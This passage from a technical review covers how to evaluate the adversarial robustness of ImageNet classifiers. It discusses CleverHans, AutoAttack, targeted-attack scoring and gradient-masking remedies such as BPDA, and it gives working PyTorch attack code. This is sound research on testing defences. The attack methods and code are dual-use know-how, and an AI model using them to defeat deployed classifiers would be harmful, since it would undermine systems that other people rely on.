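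Cinà and colleagues note that implementations from CleverHans, ART and DeepRobust are seldom among the top performers. For CleverHans, this is mainly because of which attacks it includes. It lacks DDN, the best L2 attack on CIFAR-10, which averaged 92.9%, about 11 points more than the Carlini–Wagner attack achieved in any library.

### The DeepSec critique

An evaluation can be flawed even when its code is correct. DeepSec, a 2019 platform, also tried to standardise these evaluations, with 16 attacks, 13 defended classifiers and 12 metrics. Carlini, who has made more commits to CleverHans than anyone except Goodfellow and Papernot, published a critique of it the same year. Some of his objections concerned errors in DeepSec's code that made attacks and defences look weaker than they were, but two others would have applied even if the code had been correct.

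DeepSec built its attack images against an undefended network and then tested the defended ones on those images. This measures how well attacks transfer, but the question is whether a defence can withstand an attack aimed at it. Pintor and colleagues show how large the difference can be with a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. When they used Auto-PGD to build images against the network without the compression, the defended network still classified 51% or 70% correctly, depending on the loss function. When the attack took the compression into account, accuracy was about 1%.

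DeepSec also averaged a defence's accuracy over all the attacks, although a real attacker would use the best one. If a defence has 95% accuracy under five weak attacks and 0% under a sixth, its average is 79%, but its robust accuracy is zero. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average.

CleverHans cannot prevent mistakes like these, because it leaves the choice of model, attack and settings to the user. Pintor and colleagues re-examined one defence that trains a group of networks to differ from one another. In its original evaluation, the defence kept 48% accuracy under PGD. That test allowed changes of up to ε = 0.031 but took only ten steps of 0.003, so an attack starting from the original image could change it by at most 0.030. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. CleverHans accepts the original settings without a warning, because it checks only that a single step is no larger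 than ε.

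## What does a targeted-attack score say about a defence?

Athalye and colleagues did much to establish the custom of giving each ImageNet photograph a random target label. In their 2018 tests of defences, they ran untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they gave each of 1,000 photographs a random wrong label as its target. They argued that making a classifier confuse two breeds of dog means little, and that forcing a chosen label is strictly harder than forcing any wrong one.

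Random targets reduce the problem of similar classes but do not remove it. About 120 of the 1,000 labels are dog breeds, so the random target for a photograph of a dog is another breed about 12% of the time.

### Attackers and defenders need different tests

Both arguments for random targets are about judging attacks. An untargeted attack is the harder test for a defence, as Athalye and colleagues themselves point out. A defender has to show that no method of attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

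A classifier with no defence can look robust if the test uses only random targets. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on Inception v3 changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.32 to cause any error and 0.96 to reach a random target. If changes were limited to 0.6, an untargeted attack would therefore probably succeed on most images, while an attack with random targets would probably fail on most.

The developers of adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence, cited the advice about targeted attacks to justify training on targeted attack images, and they claimed robustness only against targeted attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) replied that the advice was meant for evaluating attacks, not for training a network or showing that a defence is secure. A defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one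 that resists untargeted attacks.

### How to score a targeted attack

Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images with one random target each, and the results are:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong label before the attack | 240 |
| Correct before, target label after | 200 |
| Correct before, another wrong label after | 150 |
| Correct before and after | 410 |

The classifier labelled 760 of the 1,000 images correctly before the attack, so the targeted success rate is 200/760, or 26.3%. Some authors divide the targeted successes by all the images, which would give 20.0% here. Accuracy under attack is calculated over all the images and is 410/1,000, or 41.0%.

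Only 410 of the 760 images, or 53.9%, kept their correct label. The attack produced its target label on 26.3% of the images, and the classifier gave the remaining 150 another wrong label. Subtracting 26.3% from 100% therefore overstates how well the defence worked, because the resulting 73.7% includes those 150 misclassified images.

Even the 41.0% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. The 240 images it mislabelled before the attack count as errors whatever the attack does to them, because leaving an image unchanged is also permitted. The 410 images it still labelled correctly after the attack were each tested with only one run towards one label. A better attack might cause errors on some of these, but it could not make the other 590 count as robust. The targeted success rate of 26.3% is a lower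 bound, since a better attack could only raise it.

Suppose the evaluator also runs an untargeted attack, which breaks 300 of the 760 images, including 60 of the 410 that the targeted attack left unbroken. By itself, the untargeted attack leaves accuracy at 46.0%, so it looks weaker than the targeted one. But the two attacks together break 410 images and leave 350, so robust accuracy is at most 35.0%.

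A single random target also tests only one of 999 wrong labels. If an attack could push an image to 10 of those labels, a random target would be one of the 10 only about 1% of the time. Nine different random targets would include at least one of the 10 only about 9% of the time. The attack might still produce another wrong label while failing to reach its target, as it did for 150 images in the example, but it isn't optimised to do so.

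### Several targets make a stronger untargeted test

An evaluator can turn a targeted attack into a strong test of robust accuracy by running it on each image several times with different targets. An image counts as broken if any run makes the classifier mislabel it, even if the wrong label isn't the target.

An untargeted attack accepts any of the 999 wrong labels, but it can waste steps by raising the score of one wrong label and then another, as Tariolle and Yger found with attacks that use only a model's outputs. Fixing the target prevents this switching, and changing the target between runs makes the attack look for errors in different directions.

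Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared the two approaches using their attack Auto-PGD. These are the accuracies they measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using one adversarially trained classifier per norm. DLR is a loss function they introduced in the same paper.

| Attack | L∞, ε = 4/255 | L2, ε = 3 |
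|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy, one run | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| Untargeted, DLR loss, five random starts | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| Nine targets, DLR loss | 27.7% | 28.3% |

On ImageNet, the new loss made little difference by itself. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points only when the attack was also targeted, and part of that drop may come from using nine runs instead of five. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version did better in 35 of 36 comparisons, by more than 12 points in one case. On MNIST, it usually did slightly worse.

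The nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the unaltered image. They include every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, chosen because they are probably the easiest to reach. Choosing easy targets is the opposite of the least-likely-label rule, but it suits the aim here, which is to find any error.

CleverHans has no option for several targets, but a short loop does the job. This one continues the earlier worked example, with a limit of 4/255:

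```python
with torch.no_grad():
    z = model(x)
robust = z.argmax(1) == y_true
wrong = z.scatter(1, y_true[:, None], float("-inf"))
targets = wrong.topk(9).indices      # the nine highest wrong labels

for k in range(9):
    x_adv = projected_gradient_descent(
        model, x, eps=4/255, eps_iter=1/255, nb_iter=100, norm=np.inf,
        clip_min=0.0, clip_max=1.0, y=targets[:, k], targeted=True,
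        sanity_checks=False).detach()
    with torch.no_grad():
        robust &= model(x_adv).argmax(1) == y_true

accuracy_under_attack = robust.float().mean()
```

An image stays in `robust` only if the classifier labels it correctly before the attack and after all nine runs. PGD returns only its last image, so the loop can miss errors the classifier made on earlier ones.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

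If PGD uses a fixed step size, large steps cover the permitted region quickly but overshoot, while small steps can leave the attack stuck at a poor solution near its starting point. Auto-PGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

Let f be the quantity that the attack tries to raise. For an L∞ limit, each step of size η is

z = Π( x_k + η · sign(∇f(x_k)) )

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + 0.75 (z − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_{k−1}) )

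The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous movement, which is a form of momentum.

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted region. Croce and Hein place the checkpoints at fixed fractions of the run, with shorter gaps towards the end. Their formula puts them at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

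- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised f.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best value of f has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image so far and continues from there. The second condition detects an attack that is making no overall progress. Such an attack might raise f on three steps out of four and lose all of the gain on the fourth, which would still satisfy the 75% rule.

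With ε = 4/255, the first steps have size 8/255. If 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise f, the step size drops to 4/255. If 17 do (77%), it stays at 8/255 unless the second condition applies. An attack that halves its step at every checkpoint ends with steps of about 0.03/255.

In Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. The attack also returns the image with the highest f instead of the last one, which largely avoids the fault in CleverHans's PGD.

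The choice of loss affects an attack's strength more than the step-size rule does. Croce and Hein tested 43 defended classifiers, mostly on small images, with Auto-PGD and six versions of ordinary PGD. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.8% under the best PGD version and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered average accuracy under Auto-PGD to 48.5%.

### The targeted loss

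DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". For a correct label y and a target t, the quantity to raise is

f = (z_t − z_y) / ( z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4)) )

where z_(1) is the highest logit, z_(3) the third highest and z_(4) the fourth highest. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a German shepherd these logits:

| German shepherd | Doberman | Washer | Guacamole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

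With Doberman as the target, f is (4 − 6)/(6 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 or adding 100 to each of them leaves f at −0.5. These changes don't affect the classifier's labels, so they shouldn't affect the attack.

Untargeted cross-entropy fails this test. If the correct label has a logit of 600 and the others have 400, 300 and 100, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. The same happens with defensive distillation. A defence can therefore appear robust just because its logits are large. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Auto-PGD left 89% of images correctly labelled when it used cross-entropy, but only 0.5% when it used the untargeted DLR loss.

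CleverHans's PGD uses targeted cross-entropy when the user supplies a target. This loss avoids the problem at the start of an attack because its slope is steepest when the target's probability is tiny.

The denominator includes an average to prevent a zero gradient. The untargeted version of the loss divides by z_(1) − z_(3) instead. With that denominator, if the correct label ranked highest and the target third, the numerator would be the negative of the denominator, and the loss would stay at −1 however the logits changed.

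This loss is useful for finding errors but less suitable for measuring targeted success, because it becomes positive as soon as the target label scores above the correct one, even if a third label scores above both. The logit loss or cross-entropy is better for measuring how often the classifier gives the target label.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two existing attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which runs with the same settings on every classifier:

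| Part | Aim | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | any wrong label | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR loss | 9 targets in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted version | 9 targets in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | any wrong label | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error instead of working within a fixed limit. Its untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct label and one target, so the time and memory it needs do not grow with the number of classes. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can still work when a defence makes them useless.

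An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly after all four parts of AutoAttack. A tutorial in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates the count with a shortened version of AutoAttack on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The classifier labelled 46 correctly before the attack. The first part caused errors on 19 of those and the second on one more, which left 26 of the 50 images, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack from the Foolbox library had left 58%.

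On the ImageNet classifier with the L∞ limit, the targeted Auto-PGD runs alone were nearly as effective as all four attacks combined. They left an accuracy of 27.7%, and the full set left 27.6%, a difference of one image in 1,000. FAB alone left 28.4%, and Square Attack alone left 46.8%. The classifier's developers had reported 33.4%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. For 48 models, it gave a lower accuracy than the model's original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts.

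The other three attacks in AutoAttack guard against unusual defences. The targeted Auto-PGD runs were never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, whereas cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind and Square Attack up to 70. For defences that behave randomly, Croce and Hein switched to untargeted losses and averaged 20 gradients at each step. Cross-entropy did best on these defences, so targeting is not always an advantage. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

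### A sound protocol

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists three of its main points: use adaptive attacks, use several different kinds of attack, and check that they have converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow this advice could end up with unreliable results. A more explicit procedure for an ImageNet defence would be:

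1. State the norm, ε and the pixel scale, and test at the limit for which the developers claim robustness. Athalye and colleagues kept to each defence's own limit, because it is often easy to fool a classifier by exceeding it.
2. Run AutoAttack on the complete defence, including any processing of the image before it reaches the network. If a chosen label matters in the application, also run a targeted attack with random targets and report its success rate separately.
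3. Give each attack enough steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on what the attack needed to converge. With the code published for adversarial logit pairing, Engstrom and colleagues found that going from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly.
4. Try other step sizes too, because a flat loss does not prove that the attack has found the best image. In tests with 1,000 steps, Croce and Hein saw fixed-step PGD level off at a worse loss than Auto-PGD reached.
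5. Restart from several random points for each target, and keep the best image from each run.
6. Use more than one loss and take the worst result for each image. In a CIFAR-10 test by Zhang and colleagues, a training method called MART was 5.5 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training under 20-step PGD but only 2.1 points ahead under a Carlini–Wagner attack.
7. Record the library and its version, every setting, the number of images, the rule for choosing targets and the random seed.
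8. Design an adaptive attack, one that takes into account how this particular defence works.

The last step takes the most effort, and no library can do it automatically. An entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows why it is needed. The defence had 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because it was built on another published classifier, an evaluator made attack images against that classifier and used them on the defence, which lowered its accuracy to 64.2%.

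Adding more targets had far less effect on the same leaderboard. Several developers ran a separate multi-target attack after AutoAttack, and the largest reduction was 0.13 points. AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10, so the small reduction is not surprising. This result is weak evidence about ImageNet, where AutoAttack leaves 990 wrong labels untried.

Some failures also leave visible signs. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although attack images still exist:

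| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has more information |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
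| A much larger ε hardly raises the success rate | The larger region contains the smaller one |

The third check also works for targeted attacks. With ε = 1 on pixels from 0 to 1, the attacker can replace the cat with a photograph of guacamole. Targeted success should therefore be 100% for every label the classifier ever gives, and a lower rate means the attack has a problem. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, so passing all five checks does not prove that the gradients are useful.

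### How robust are the best ImageNet classifiers?

Croce and colleagues maintain a public ranking of robust classifiers, with AutoAttack as the standard test. For ImageNet, they use an L∞ limit of 4/255, half the limit in the earlier CleverHans example. The table shows selected entries, as of May 2026, from the list that accompanies their downloadable models. That list omits a few models from the full leaderboard. Model sizes are in millions of parameters and are the usual ones for each architecture.

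| Rank | Classifier | Size | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 197 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L (Liu, 2023) | 197 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L (Liu, 2023) | 198 | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 8 | Swin-B (Liu, 2023) | 88 | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| 16 | ConvNeXt-T with a modified first stage | 29 | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| 23 | Swin-B (Mo, 2022) | 88 | 74.66% | 38.30% |
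| 25 | ResNet-50 (Salman, 2020) | 26 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| 27 | ResNet-50 (Engstrom, 2019) | 26 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 30 | ResNet-50, no defence | 26 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The best robust accuracy has about doubled since 2019. Larger networks generally do better, but training matters at least as much. Two classifiers with the same Swin-B design differ by 18 points, and a ConvNeXt-T with 29 million parameters beats the weaker one by 11 points. The ranking's newest ImageNet entries date from 2024, so it may not include the best existing classifier.

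The 0.12-point gap between first and second place is too small to mean much, since it amounts to six of the 5,000 images in the evaluation. A different sample can shift a score by more than that. For example, another Swin-B has a robust accuracy of 51.56% in the ranking, while *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 53.1% for it on a sample of 1,000 images, with the same attack and limit.

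In the same paper, two models changed order when AutoAttack replaced a 100-step PGD attack. A WideResNet-50-2 had 48.4% accuracy under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while XCiT-S12, a small vision transformer, had 46.0% and 43.1%. The 0.7-point difference under AutoAttack is small, but the ranking by Croce and colleagues, which uses a larger sample, also puts XCiT-S12 ahead.

These figures indicate how high a targeted success rate could be, but none of them measures it directly. The top classifier labels 3,931 of the 5,000 images correctly, and AutoAttack breaks 947 of those, or 24%. An image has to lose its correct label to get the target label, so if AutoAttack found every image that can be broken, no targeted attack at this limit could succeed on more than 24%. It may have missed some, so the true ceiling could be higher. The success rate for random targets is probably well below that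 ceiling.

The ranking also covers only certain kinds of defence. Croce and colleagues generally require a classifier to have non-zero gradients, to give the same output for the same input, and to contain no optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. The rules make AutoAttack's figures more trustworthy, but a highly ranked defence still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. The organisers invite outsiders to submit results from stronger attacks.

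### Is CleverHans still the baseline?

The developers of CleverHans wanted their library to be the common test that makes results comparable, and AutoAttack now has much of that role. *VanillaBench* (2026), which takes 30 robust ImageNet models from the leaderboard, describes AutoAttack as widely accepted. *Reducing information dependency* and the paper on human-aligned categorisation also use it. CleverHans contains none of AutoAttack's four parts, so its users need a separate package to get a figure they can compare with the leaderboard.

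It is harder to tell how many researchers still use CleverHans for their other attacks. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers with PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack, both with 20 steps, ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They don't name an attack library in their account of the evaluation, so the code could have come from CleverHans, another library or the researchers themselves. People still download CleverHans roughly 1,700 times a month, but this doesn't show that they publish results with it. On present evidence, it is one of several sources of attack code, and there is no good reason to treat it as the standard baseline for new ImageNet defences.

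## Which ImageNet defences failed under stronger targeted attacks, and which held?

Three prominent ImageNet defences published in 2018 lost nearly all their accuracy when outside researchers attacked them properly. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attack images made against it, kept most of its accuracy under stronger attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy under a weaker attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack | Targeted success of the stronger attack |
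|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations | over 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 55.7% | 42.6% | not reported |

The stronger attacks all aimed at random target labels and stayed within limits the developers had used. Those limits differ from row to row, so the table is not a ranking of the defences.

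### Gradient masking and how to get round it

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially.

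They describe three forms, each with its own remedy:

| Form | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no useful slope | Use a smooth stand-in for that step when computing gradients |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence changes the image or network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation) |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long chain of computation shrinks the gradient to nothing or makes it enormous | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

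Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight evenly spaced levels. On the 0-to-255 scale, 122 and 123 both become 109.3. Small changes like this leave the output unchanged, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and PGD has no direction to move in.

The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had taken its place. Many defences clean up an image without altering it much, so the cleaned image g(x) is close to x. The simplest stand-in is then the straight-through estimator from the attacks on printed images, which has a slope of 1. If f is the classifier's loss, this gives

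∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. If the gradient points towards a higher value, the attack raises the value of 122 by one at each step. For the first five steps, the classifier still receives 109.3. At the sixth, the value reaches 128, which rounds to 145.7. The rounding has therefore helped the attacker by turning a change of 6 in the image into a change of about 36 in the classifier's input.

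Because these gradients are only approximate, BPDA usually needs more steps. The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

PGD in CleverHans can use BPDA if the user wraps the model. This code continues the earlier worked example:

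```python
def eight_levels(x):
    return torch.round(x * 7) / 7

class SkipBackwards(torch.nn.Module):
    """Applies a transformation forwards and ignores it backwards."""
    def __init__(self, net, transform):
        super().__init__()
        self.net, self.transform = net, transform
    def forward(self, x):
        with torch.no_grad():
            change = self.transform(x) - x
        return self.net(x + change)

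defended = SkipBackwards(model, eight_levels)
```

PyTorch treats `change` as a constant, so the network receives the transformed image while the gradient reaches `x` unchanged. Calling `projected_gradient_descent` with `defended` instead of `model` attacks the whole defence.

Attackers need a different method when a defence makes gradients vanish. Some defences do this by running an optimisation loop g that replaces each image with a similar one from a restricted set, such as the images a generator can produce. The attacker can write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack then adjusts z without differentiating through the loop. No attack on the ImageNet defences in this section needed this method.

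Developers sometimes publish evidence of masking without recognising it. Thermometer encoding, a defence tested on CIFAR-10, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on images built against a different network. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack was too weak. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone.

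### Image transformations

Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed to disrupt attacks by altering each image before classifying it. They tested five transformations:

- cropping and rescaling
- reducing the number of colour levels
- JPEG compression
- total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly
- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs

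In their tests, the best of these kept a ResNet-50's accuracy above 60%. Their own white-box attacks failed, which they credited partly to randomness that the attacker could not see, calling it "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses".

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced these results on Inception v3 and then matched their attack to each transformation. Cropping and rescaling is random but differentiable, so they averaged gradients over many crops. Colour reduction and JPEG compression are fixed but not differentiable, so they used BPDA. The last two transformations are random and non-differentiable, so attacking them required both methods. Even with the strongest defence, the model gave every image its randomly chosen target label, and accuracy fell to 0%.

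The attacks needed only the smallest limit that Guo and colleagues had considered, a change whose L2 norm is 1% of the image's. Athalye and colleagues convert this to a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in their text but 0.005 in their table. The smaller figure is probably right, because colour values in a typical photograph have a root mean square of about 0.5, and 1% of that is 0.005, or about 1.3 steps out of 255.

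This result refutes the argument that secret randomness protects a classifier. Athalye and colleagues did not know the random draws, but knowing how the defence generates them is enough to find an image that fools the classifier on average across those draws.

Guo and colleagues later suggested, more cautiously, that quilting might hold up better if the attacker did not know the exact process. Athalye and colleagues accept that this is possible. But this is a different kind of secret, because the process is the same for every image and would offer no protection once it leaked. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. Query access alone would allow the label-based and score-based attacks described earlier, and nobody appears to have shown that quilting withstands them.

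### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie, who later led the work on feature denoising, and other colleagues proposed a defence that resizes each image at random and then pads it with a random border. For Inception v3, the defence picks a random width from 299 to 330 pixels and places the resized image at a random position in a 331 × 331 pixel square. A 299-pixel image can go in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, and all the widths together give 12,528 combinations of size and position.

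The developers tried three attacks. They designed one without accounting for the defence, one against a single fixed pattern, and the strongest against a small fixed set of patterns at once. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 32.8% on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The developers dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge anyway.

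An attacker using expectation over transformation doesn't need to try every pattern, only a few new ones at each step. With ten patterns per step, 1,000 steps take 10,000 forward and backward passes, which a modern graphics card can finish in minutes. The developers' strongest attack used the same few patterns throughout, so its images fitted those patterns and often failed on others.

With fresh draws, Athalye and colleagues reached every random target and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image ten times out of ten. An image that fooled the classifier with 90% of patterns would pass that test only about 35% of the time, so the attack images must have worked with almost all patterns.

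Even if the attack had needed far more computation, that would have been a weak argument for the method. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting the attacker to fewer than several thousand steps is artificial, and that a defence does not make a classifier more robust by slowing an attack from one second to ten.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to bring PGD-based adversarial training to ImageNet, where nobody had made it work. Their version trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. It took 53 graphics cards about six days and reached only 3.9% accuracy under attack. They then added a penalty that compares the logits of each clean image x with those of its attacked version x̃:

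total loss = training loss + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖₂²

If the logits are 5, 2 and 1 for the clean image and 4, 4 and 1 for the attacked one, the penalty is the squared distance between them, 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. It is meant to train the network to treat the two images as essentially the same. But halving all the logits would cut the penalty to 1.25 without changing either label, so a network can reduce the penalty without becoming more robust.

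With this penalty, accuracy under attack rose to 27.9% on Inception v3. Kannan and colleagues used CleverHans to run eight attacks, all targeted at a random or the least likely label, and reported the lowest accuracy. The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could change a pixel by at most 20/255. That is too little to cross the permitted range, which is 32/255 wide at ε = 16/255.

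Engstrom and colleagues attacked the released ImageNet model with ordinary PGD, using random targets and up to 1,000 steps. They only needed to run the attack for more steps. At the same perturbation limit of 16/255, the model gave 98.6% of images their target label and classified only 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. In plots around individual images, the loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's, and the attack took longer to cross it.

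The defence's developers accepted this result but replied that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The comparison is indeed imperfect, because the attacked model was a residual network, while the 27.9% belongs to Inception v3. The attacked model had also learned only from clean images, apart from the pairing penalty, which is not the training that the paper mainly recommends. But a claim about models that nobody else can test deserves little weight, and a ten-step attack was too weak to establish it.

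In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also tested the recommended recipe. They trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images and 200 labels, and tested a logit-pairing model that Kannan and colleagues had released for that dataset. Both groups used CleverHans. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images under PGD with random targets at ε = 16/255. The ten-step attack used steps of 2/255, and the 400-step attacks used steps of 4/255.

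| Training | No attack | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logit pairing, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half attacked images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked images, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only attacked images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Only attacked images, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

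The released model looks like the most robust of the six under a ten-step attack, but it is far behind every adversarially trained network under the strongest attack. Both tests used attack code from the same library, so the reversal comes from the settings.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that pairing adds little to adversarial training, citing the gain from 16.3% to 16.5%. That is two images in 1,000, and accuracy on clean images fell by 4.2 points. With half the training images attacked, as Kannan and colleagues recommended, pairing adds 4.1 points, which is harder to dismiss. However, training only on attacked images, without pairing, did better than this combination.

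The experiments on MNIST show more clearly how the method hinders attacks without making the network robust. Mosbach and colleagues tested logit squeezing, a related method that takes less computation than pairing and penalises large logits directly. Accuracy was 70.6% with the usual PGD settings. More and larger steps reduced it to 39.0%, and 10,000 random starts reduced it to 5.0%. Under the same three attacks, an adversarially trained network's accuracy was 95.2%, 92.7% and 88.0%.

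Logit squeezing left the loss surface full of small peaks where gradient steps get stuck, and for some images only a few starting points led to a wrong label. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 100 runs find a wrong label about 10% of the time, and 10,000 runs almost always find one.

SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, reduced accuracy to 54.1%, about 16 points lower than PGD with the usual settings. The gap for the adversarially trained network was only about 2 points. The larger gap here suggested masking, but PGD eventually reduced accuracy to 5.0%, so a gradient-free attack can reveal masking without showing how severe it is.

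### Adversarial training at ImageNet scale

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reported 52.5% accuracy from plain adversarial training on ImageNet, against a ten-step targeted PGD attack with ε = 16/255. Earlier that year, Kannan and colleagues had got only 3.9% with the same attack settings, which made the method look almost useless on ImageNet.

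Xie and colleagues used a larger network than Kannan and colleagues, ResNet-152, and trained it only on attacked images, each made with 30 PGD steps. Training took about 52 hours on 128 graphics cards. They also reported accuracy under PGD, the strongest attack they tried, while Kannan and colleagues reported the worst result from a wider range of settings. Xie and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between such different systems, but the difference in testing can hardly explain a gap of nearly 50 points by itself. The earlier attempt probably didn't train the network well enough.

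Their own addition, feature denoising, came from looking inside the network. A small perturbation of the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, until parts of the image with nothing relevant in them produce strong signals. A denoising block smooths these signals. For the signal x_i at position i, the best version computes a weighted average over all positions:

y_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j, with the weights w_ij summing to 1

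The weights are larger for positions with similar signals, so averaging preserves patterns that recur across the image and reduces isolated noise. Because smoothing can also remove useful information, the block then passes the smoothed signal y through a small learned layer and adds the result to the original signal. Training failed without this addition.

Xie and colleagues put four such blocks into ResNet-152. All the attacks below had random targets, and accuracy is the share of images that kept their correct label.

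| Network | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 62.3% | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| The same with denoising | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The accuracy of the network with denoising fell by 10.2 points when the attack went from 10 steps to 100, but by only 2.9 more from 100 to 2,000. The first drop came about partly because the ten-step attack used steps of 1.6/255, so it could move a colour value by at most 16/255, half the width of the allowed region. The attack made little further progress between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Logit pairing, by contrast, kept almost no accuracy once the attack was long enough.

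Most of the robustness came from adversarial training. Denoising raised accuracy by 3.4 points under the longest attack, but it also raised accuracy on clean images by 3.0 points. The network without denoising still classified about 63% of the images it had originally got right, compared with 65% for the network with denoising. The denoising blocks do seem to help, since blocks with the smoothing removed did worse in a shorter test.

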